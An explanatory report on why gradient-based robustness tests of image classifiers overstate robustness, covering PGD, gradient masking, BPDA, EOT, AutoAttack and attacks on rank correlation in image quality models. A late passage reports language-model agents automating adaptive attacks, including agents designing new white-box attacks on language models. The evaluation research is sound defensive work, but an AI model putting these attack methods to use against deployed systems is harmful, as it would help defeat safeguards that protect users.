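# Limits of gradient-based robustness tests: query-based black-box attacks and attacks on rank correlation

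## Background: adversarial attacks, access to the model, and rank correlation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model's output wrong. In the usual example, an attacker alters a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labeled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model resists such changes. It matters most where someone stands to gain from a wrong output, as with spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition.

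Researchers measure a model's robustness by attacking it. Most use a method that follows the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the model's error fastest. Such a test can overstate robustness in two ways. First, following the gradient may fail to find adversarial examples even when they exist nearby, and an attack that only submits inputs and reads outputs may then find them. Second, the quantity under test may have no useful gradient. An example is the agreement between a model's ranking of a set of images and human viewers' ranking of the same set. This agreement is defined only for a set of images, not for a single image.

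### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $x$ for an image with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the classifier. A loss function $L$ turns the model's output into a number that grows as the output fits the label less well. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

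$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm it limits the change to each pixel separately, and under the $\ell_2$ norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, common in tests on small colour photographs, lets each colour value change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

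The attacker has an adversarial example if the classifier gives $x+\delta$ a label other than $y$. Maximising the loss is only a means of finding one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe the loss as a surrogate, a function that, when maximised, should push the input out of its correct class.

The definition also assumes that no change within the budget alters what the image shows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It fails for large budgets. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey.

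### Projected gradient descent and the first-order adversary

Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a neural network of ordinary size, so attackers approximate it in steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard procedure. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it starts at a random point near the clean image,

$$x^{(0)} = x+u,\qquad u_i\sim\text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon),$$

and then repeats the update

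$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the model's parameters held fixed. For each pixel, the sign function keeps the gradient's direction, up or down, and discards its size. An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each pixel separately, so if the loss is roughly linear nearby, it rises most when every pixel moves by the full step size $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the nearest allowed image by clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and then to the range from 0 to 1.

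Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50, with $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $\alpha=0.01$, and the random start puts it at 0.515. If the gradient is positive, the first step takes the pixel to 0.525. A second step in the same direction would take it to 0.535, but the projection cuts it back to 0.53. The gradient's sign may flip later because the other pixels have also changed, and the pixel's value then starts to decrease. The procedure is called descent, although it increases the loss, because it descends the negative of the loss. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is a version that takes a single step of length $\varepsilon$ from the clean image.

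The loss has many peaks within the budget, and the peak that PGD reaches depends on where it starts. Evaluators therefore run it from several random starting points and count the model as fooled if any run succeeds. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a typical set-up of 20 steps of length $0.25\varepsilon$ with three restarts, and took the worst result for each image.

PGD is a first-order attack, meaning that it chooses its steps using the gradient of a loss with respect to the input. It owes much of its standing to an argument by Mądry and colleagues that it can represent all first-order attacks. They took test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From this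 they conjectured that no first-order attack will find significantly better local maxima than PGD does, and in this sense they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

This is an unproven conjecture based on experiments, and it compares PGD only with other methods that use the gradient. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated peaks with much higher loss might exist. They found evidence that first-order methods rarely reach such peaks, which leaves open whether another kind of search could.

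*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* claims more about attacks outside the first-order class than its evidence supports. It states that a network trained to resist PGD would resist a range of attacks that "encompasses all current approaches", and it predicts that adversaries without gradients would do worse. It tested this with transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and then applies them to the target. These attacks were weaker than PGD on the networks themselves, which reduced accuracy to 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy under transfer never fell below 95.4% and 64.2%. But the transfer attacks did not query the target during the search, and the paper tested no attack that queries the target thousands of times and adapts to each output.

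### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An attack that succeeds on an input proves that the model is not robust there. An attack that fails leaves the question open, since another search might succeed. Let $R^{*}(\varepsilon)$ be the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, and let $R_a(\varepsilon)$ be the share still correct after one particular attack $a$. Then

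$$R^{*}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;R_a(\varepsilon)\quad\text{for every attack } a .$$

If the evaluator runs several attacks and counts an input as lost when any of them succeeds, the bound can only tighten.

Ordinary accuracy does not have this problem, because a random sample of test images gives an unbiased estimate of it. But random sampling is of little use for finding a worst case. If a system fails once in a billion trials, as in an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that the average loss under any given attack is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. They call the gap between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Nobody can compute this gap directly. Scionis, Melis and colleagues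 (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that standard evaluations still cannot show whether a high robust accuracy comes from a strong defence or a weak attack.

The *MNIST Challenge* (2017) shows how much the bound for a fixed network depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues released an MNIST classifier and ranked the attacks that researchers submitted, all with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. FGSM left the network's accuracy at 96.36%. PGD with 100 steps reduced it to 92.52%, and 50 random restarts reduced it to 89.62%. Square Attack, which queries the model and uses no gradients, reached 88.25% in January 2020, and the best entry reached 88.00% in August 2021. That entry fooled the network on 836 more of the 10,000 test images than FGSM did. A variant of PGD with more varied starting points reached 88.13%, so plain PGD with 50 restarts had overestimated the network's accuracy under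 first-order attacks by about 1.5 percentage points.

Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Croce and Hein report an MNIST classifier for which the lower and upper bounds are close. Formal verification guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack, the group of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, reduced accuracy to 93.96%. The true value therefore lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points, and the 96.38% that the classifier's developers had reported was at least 2.42 points too high. Such guarantees are hard to obtain for larger networks because formal verification scales poorly, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). For most models, an evaluator has only the upper bound that attacks provide.

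### Levels of access to the model

Attacks differ in what the attacker can learn about the model. The three levels below follow NIST's taxonomy, except that NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data.

| What the attacker obtains | Name of the attack | What the search can use |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters, and so the gradients | White-box attack, such as PGD | The direction in which the loss rises fastest |
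| Numerical outputs, such as class probabilities or a quality score | Score-based attack | Differences between the numbers for nearby inputs |
| Only the final label, or a yes-or-no outcome | Decision-based attack, also called hard-label | Whether an input has crossed a boundary |

Score-based and decision-based attacks are both query-based black-box attacks, in which the attacker submits inputs and sees only the outputs. Transfer attacks can work without querying the target, though some attackers query it to train a substitute model.

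The levels of access are cumulative, since anyone who has the parameters can also run the model and read its scores and labels. An evaluator with full access can therefore use a query-based attack and ignore the gradients, so an ideal white-box attacker does at least as well as a query-based one with the same budget. If a query-based attack beats PGD on the same model, PGD's search has failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this result among the signs of gradient masking, a property of a model that makes its gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist.

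Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular model or defence under test. The evidence that standard attacks with default settings are effective comes only from older defences.

### Image quality models and correlation

Unlike a classifier, which outputs a label, an image quality assessment (IQA) model outputs a number that predicts how good an image looks to people. Engineers use these models to compare image-processing algorithms and to tune image recommendation systems. A no-reference (NR-IQA) model scores an image without a pristine original to compare it with. Its target is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating human viewers give the image.

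An attacker can try to raise or lower the predicted score without visibly changing the image. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models*, point out that success is harder to define here than in classification, where an attack succeeds if it changes the label. A continuous score has no natural threshold for how much it must change.

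Researchers judge quality models by error measures and correlation measures, and *Beyond Score Changes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. Error measures, such as the mean squared error, use the difference between prediction and target on each image. Correlation measures compare the list of predictions for a whole set of images with the list of MOS values. Three correlation coefficients are common, and all range from −1 to 1.

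Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line. For predicted scores $s_i$ and opinion scores $m_i$ with means $\bar s$ and $\bar m$, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}} .$$

Spearman's rank-order correlation coefficient (SROCC) is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks. With $n$ images, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of image $i$, it simplifies to

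$$\text{SROCC}=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Kendall's coefficient compares two ranked lists of the same $n$ images by counting pairs. A pair is concordant if the same image ranks higher in both lists, and discordant if the order is reversed. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs and no ties, the coefficient is $(C-D)$ divided by the number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$.

Take five invented images, with scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

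| Image | MOS | Model's score | Rank by MOS | Rank by model | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 66 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 65 | 60 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 58 | 62 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 51 | 55 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 44 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so SROCC is $1-(6\times 2)/(5\times 24)=0.9$. Only one of the ten pairs, B and C, is discordant, so Kendall's coefficient is $(9-1)/10=0.8$. Pearson's coefficient is about 0.94.

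If an attacker raises every score by 15 points, the order stays the same and SROCC is still 0.9. Yang and colleagues make this objection, in *Beyond Score Changes*, to attacks that aim only at large score changes. If the attacker instead moves the five scores to 54, 57, 58, 61 and 62, the average change is only 7.4 points, but the order becomes the exact reverse of the human one and SROCC falls to −1.

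The result also depends on which list is the reference. The objective in *Beyond Score Changes* compares the model's scores after the attack with its own scores before the attack, which in this example gives −0.9. Comparing the scores after the attack with MOS instead measures how far the attacked model departs from human judgement.

### One input or a whole dataset

Robust accuracy is an average of separate outcomes, one for each input, and so is the average loss. Each perturbation $\delta_i$ has its own budget and affects only its own term, so the joint maximisation splits into independent ones:

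$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)\;=\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta_i}L(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i).$$

With a per-input objective, an evaluator can attack 10,000 images one at a time and in any order. Attacks on a single label and attacks on a single quality score both have per-input objectives.

SROCC is a dataset-level objective. The attacker wants to solve

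$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\;\text{SROCC}\big(f(x_1+\delta_1),\dots,f(x_n+\delta_n)\,;\;m_1,\dots,m_n\big),$$

and this number exists only for the whole set. In the table above, an attacker who raises B's score from 60 to 63 moves it past C and lifts SROCC to 1, which helps the model. If the attacker has already raised C to 65, the same change to B alters no rank and has no effect on SROCC. The right perturbation for one image therefore depends on what the attacker does to the others, and because ranks change only in jumps, the gradient gives no help in choosing it.

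## How multi-step gradient attacks miss adversarial inputs

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier's robustness. The gradient may be zero, wrong or random, or it may be the correct gradient of a loss whose maximum is not an adversarial example. The attacker may also choose a bad step size, stop too early, or leave part of the system out of the calculation.

Most of the evidence comes from attempts to break published defences. A defence is a change to a classifier, its training or its handling of inputs that is meant to make it robust.

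### Missing, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. The developers of all nine had claimed, without a mathematical proof, that their defences were robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits the developers had set. They sorted the causes of obfuscated gradients into three groups and proposed a remedy for each.

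Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because a step in the defence is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. For example, thermometer encoding with ten levels replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the string 1111110000, which has a 1 for every threshold (0.1, 0.2 and so on) that the pixel exceeds. A small change to the pixel usually changes no digit, so the derivative is zero except at the thresholds, where a digit jumps and the derivative does not exist.

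Attackers can get around a non-differentiable step with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended network unchanged to get its true output, but replaces the step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, a ramp replaces each jump. If the step returns nearly the same image it received, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many iterations still leads to adversarial examples.

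On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, the attack in the original evaluation of thermometer encoding left an accuracy of 50%, and BPDA reduced it to 0%. The original evaluation also reported 80% accuracy when the encoding was combined with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples computed during training. BPDA reduced that figure to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding. Because the combined network had trained against a weak attack, it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

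Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices each time it runs. One defence in the study resized each image to a random size and padded it at random. A gradient computed for one random choice may be of little use for the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over several random transformations $t_1,\dots,t_k$ at every step:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y).$$

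The resizing defence's developers attacked it using a small fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur in defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input, because the gradient of the whole loop is a product of one factor per pass. If each pass halves the gradient, fifty passes shrink it by a factor of about $10^{15}$. An attacker can avoid this problem by searching over a different variable. Suppose the defence computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the loop. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged,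 so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and then searches over $z$ using the gradient of $f(h(z))$, which doesn't require differentiating the loop.

This remedy did not fully work on Defense-GAN, the one defence that Athalye and colleagues circumvented only partially. Defense-GAN replaces an image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. The remedy would have defeated a perfect version of the defence, but the real one finds the closest image only approximately. They used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of images.

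### How a confident classifier loses its gradient

Ordinary rounding can also mask gradients, without any defence. Take a classifier with two classes. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each class: $z_y$ for the correct class and $z_o$ for the other. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_y$ and $p_o$, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x\text{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+p_o\,\nabla_x z_o .$$

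If the correct logit leads by 30, $p_o$ is about $e^{-30}$, or $9.4\times10^{-14}$, and $p_y-1$ is its negative. The gradient is tiny, but its size alone would not stop PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign.

The problem comes from 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The probability $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and the first term of the gradient becomes zero. The second term stays nonzero because 32-bit numbers can represent very small values when they aren't added to much larger ones. PGD therefore chooses each step to raise the wrong class's logit, without accounting for the step's effect on the correct class's logit.

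This rounding can make PGD change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises $z_y$ at a rate of 0.5 and $z_o$ at a rate of 0.2. The attacker should darken the pixel, since brightening it widens the correct class's lead. But the rounded gradient is $0\times0.5+9.4\times10^{-14}\times0.2$, which is positive, so PGD brightens the pixel.

With a larger lead, the second term also becomes zero. The smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about $1.2\times10^{-38}$, which corresponds to a lead of about 87. Once $p_o$ also becomes zero, the whole gradient is zero and PGD does not move.

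A margin loss avoids the problem because it uses the logits directly, as $z_o-z_y$. Its gradient is $\nabla_x z_o-\nabla_x z_y$ however large the lead is. For the pixel above, the gradient is $0.2-0.5=-0.3$, so PGD correctly darkens the pixel.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure in undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The gradient was small but not zero for an image whose leading logit was ahead by 36.6, and exactly zero for another whose leading logit was ahead by 97.8. In a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, PGD's first gradient was zero for all 1,000 images tested.

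They then attacked two versions of this network with an improved form of PGD, once with cross-entropy and once with a margin loss. The table gives the robust accuracy.

| Training images | Loss | 8/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Margin | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
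| Clear bubbles and ambiguous marks | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace an empty bubble with a filled one, so the true robust accuracy is zero. The attack with cross-entropy loss instead gave robust accuracies of 100% and 64.4%.

Croce and Hein found an equally large gap for a defended CIFAR-10 classifier. Its accuracy was 89.48% under an attack using cross-entropy loss and 0% under one using a loss based on logit differences. They also point out that multiplying every logit by a constant changes none of the classifier's decisions but can make its cross-entropy gradient vanish. In one model they tested, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel until they divided the logits by a constant, after which PGD estimated the model's robustness much more accurately.

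### Wrong losses, missing components and weak settings

A gradient attack can also fail when the gradients are sound. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. By then nearly all developers tested their defences with attacks adapted to them, but Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using only well-known techniques. For each defence they recorded their first hypotheses, some of their failed attempts and the final attack.

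One of the thirteen defenses is a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. It adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits shift, on the assumption that adversarial examples are less stable than normal images. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks with a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the objectives of the usual attacks make their results easy to detect. PGD keeps increasing the loss, so the classifier ends up unusually confident in the wrong class. Attacks that minimize the change to the image stop next to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label.

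Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose a different loss: they took a normal image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's logits. This lowered the detection rate to 17%. Averaging over the noise with EOT lowered it to 0%, and the classifier mislabelled every image. They call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser may return an image that does not fool the system.

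Another defence compresses each image with a Fourier-type transform before classifying it. Its developers showed that compression made adversarial examples harmless, but they had computed those examples for the classifier alone, even though the compression step was fully differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues attacked compression and classifier together and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 required for an undefended model.

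Poor settings explain most of the result for a third defence, an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions. Nothing in its design seemed likely to mask gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected standard attacks to work. They also noticed that the reported robustness was higher than that of a leading adversarially trained model, and that the developers had run PGD for only ten steps. Their hypothesis was that the attack had not converged. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, adding one change after another:

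| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Developers' evaluation | 48.4% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs for each image | 7% |
| A different gradient attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeated runs of that attack | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps brought no further gain. Brendel and Bethge's attack found the remaining adversarial inputs. It starts from a misclassified image far outside the perturbation budget and follows the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the clean image, so it reaches inputs that PGD misses when moving outwards from the clean image.

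### Why more steps do not replace an adaptive attack

Extra gradient steps can help very little against the k-Winners-Take-All defence. In each layer, the defence keeps only the largest activations (10% in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which activations it keeps, which makes the output jump. Its developers chose this design to make the gradient useless. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version that also used adversarial training.

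Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the developers' 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss close to clean images and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even where no pixel had changed by more than 0.1%. The gradient depended only on the flat stretch around the current point, so it could not be used to predict the next jump.

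They concluded that an attacker needed the average slope over a wider region. Their final attack estimated this average at every step from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%.

Running PGD for more steps helps only if the gradient is informative and the loss is appropriate. On the ballot images where the gradient is zero, PGD doesn't change the image, however many steps it takes. Random restarts may not help, because the gradient may also be zero at the new starting points. Against the noise-based detector, more steps make the image easier to detect, because they raise the classifier's confidence further.

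An adaptive attack deals with such causes directly. Athalye and colleagues define it as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. If the developers later modify the defence to stop that attack, it no longer counts as adaptive, and a new one is needed. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the test data in ordinary machine learning, which developers should not use to improve a model.

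"Adaptive" describes an attack's design and "black-box" describes the attacker's access to the model, so an attack can be one without the other. The logit-matching attack on the detector was adaptive but used full access to the model. Square Attack with its default settings is black-box but not adapted to the model under test.

A black-box attack that is not adapted to the defence can be as misleading as plain PGD. The developers of ME-Net, a defence that drops random pixels and reconstructs the image, reported that it withstood one score-based and one decision-based attack. Tramèr and colleagues objected that both attacks perform poorly against any randomised defence. Croce and Hein measured a similar weakness on a randomised CIFAR-10 classifier. Its accuracy was 78.61% under Square Attack, even after they modified the attack to average over 20 runs of the model, but 48.81% under a gradient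 attack with averaged gradients.

### AutoAttack and the limits of a fixed ensemble

Designing an attack for each defence takes expertise, and developers may do it badly when they test their own work. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the defence as failing on an input if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ so that the search can explore the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

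The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, which gave the best results against randomised defences. The other uses a variant of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss,

$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin. The denominator cancels any constant that multiplies all the logits, so a model cannot hide its gradient through scale alone. AutoAttack's variant aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The ratio needs at least three classes, and Mahmood and colleagues therefore used only the numerator for their ballot classifiers.

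The third member, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth is Square Attack, which a broken gradient cannot affect.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised models from published papers. It measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported on 48 of the models, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points on 13. Combining different attacks helped because each one alone overestimated the robustness of some models. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy up to 89 points higher than the best attack on the same model. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

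AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Researchers often treat Square Attack, its gradient-free component, as a safeguard against obfuscated gradients. For example, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, obfuscated gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results.

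That inference holds only if Square Attack is strong on the model in question, and often it is not. On the CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 89.48% accuracy when attacked with the cross-entropy loss, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 35.82%, although the true figure was zero. AutoAttack as a whole overestimated the robustness of the k-Winners-Take-All defence. Square Attack was the strongest of its four attacks, reducing accuracy to 20.44%, and the full ensemble reduced it to 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced it to 0.16% with nearly the same budget. The two teams may have tested different trained networks, since they quote slightly different original accuracies, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points.

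The RobustBench leaderboard partly accounts for such gaps by listing each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack accuracy, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. The paper's own method automatically selects existing attacks to form an ensemble. This saves manual effort, but it will not produce a new loss for a new kind of detector.

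### Warning signs and a test of the attack itself

An evaluator can often tell that a gradient attack has failed before finding a better one. Besides the case in which a black-box attack beats a white-box one, Athalye and colleagues list three signs of masking:

- A single gradient step finds more adversarial examples than many steps do.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
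- Some accuracy remains when the attacker has an unlimited budget.

Every gradient-masking defence the researchers knew of showed at least one of the four signs, but they warn that the list may not cover every case.

Developers can misread signs of gradient masking. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined combines several networks through an error-correcting code. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniform grey. Accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew, which they took as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues took the remaining 40% as proof that it did. In the source code, they found a chain of sigmoid, logarithm and softmax operations followed by another logarithm, which made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and switching to a margin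 loss reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class five times reduced it to under 5%.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed an active test. It plants adversarial examples in a slightly modified copy of the model and checks whether the attack can find them. For each clean image the test works as follows:

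1. The evaluator samples many points well inside the perturbation budget and at least one point exactly on its edge.
2. The evaluator passes all these points through the network without its last layer and records the resulting features.
3. The evaluator trains a new last layer to separate the inner points from the edge points. If it separates them perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example for the clean image, because it lies within the budget and has a different label. If not, the evaluator skips the image.
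4. The evaluator runs the original attack on this new two-class model. A random search with about the same number of queries shows how hard the task is.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. A low score means the attack misses adversarial examples that certainly exist.

Thirteen defences have weaknesses that are now known, and the original evaluations of eleven of them failed the test. Two of the thirteen had not been broken before the test was applied. The attack used to evaluate one of these scored 0.04 because a mistake in the code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With the mistake corrected and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence was a detector that the original attack had ignored.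 A new attack on the classifier and detector together reduced its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. One flawed evaluation passed because its attack worked properly but was given the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones. Where a prediction was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test cannot catch this error because its modified classifier labels every clean image correctly. Another attack was weak but passed because the task was so easy that random search alone succeeded on more than 75% of images. The evaluator can adjust the difficulty, but a test that is too hard may fail a good attack.

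For two of the thirteen defences, the improved attack came from AutoAttack's collection. It broke both defences but still failed the test, so a stronger attack probably exists.

### Adaptive attacks since 2025

Recent work still finds defences that look robust until someone adapts the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification, which should remove the perturbation. One defence, Hyperprior, lost its robustness under adaptive attacks, which is typical of gradient masking. Another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy. PGD with the true gradients was the best or nearly the best attack on it, which suggests that its gradients are informative. At a large budget of 16/255, however, BPDA with a neural network as the smooth replacement sometimes did better. This comparison covers only a few defences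 of one type, so it cannot show how often standard tests overstate robustness.

Language-model agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 could not be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 51 real implementations of image defences. An agent succeeded on a defence if its attack cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11.

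The agents had to work in stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running as functions from images to class probabilities, made 22 of them differentiable, and produced a working single-step attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. In one case, an agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that was the sum of the pixel values. The code ran, but the gradient was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that PGD could follow without finding adversarial examples, the agents never found the right fix.

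Messy code caused much of the difficulty. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer of the two models, dates from early 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help designed new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

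### Where gradient attacks come close to the best known

Most of the dramatic failures involve defences with unusual components or training objectives. Plain adversarial training has a much better record. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for the two adversarially trained models in their study. Four years later, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that among defences without a mathematical guarantee, only adversarial training and its variants had held up over time.

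For such models, a strong gradient attack comes close to the best known result. Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, whose published robust accuracy was 47.04%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 44.75% with cross-entropy and to 44.28% with the DLR loss. The full AutoAttack ensemble reached 44.04%, 0.24 points lower. Square Attack, which uses only queries, left 53.10% on its own, so relying on queries would have overstated this network's robustness far more than relying on gradients.

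AutoAttack did not improve on the published figure for one of the 49 models, and this case supports the same view. The model's developers had measured a robust accuracy of 52.81% using a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, while AutoAttack gave 52.84%.

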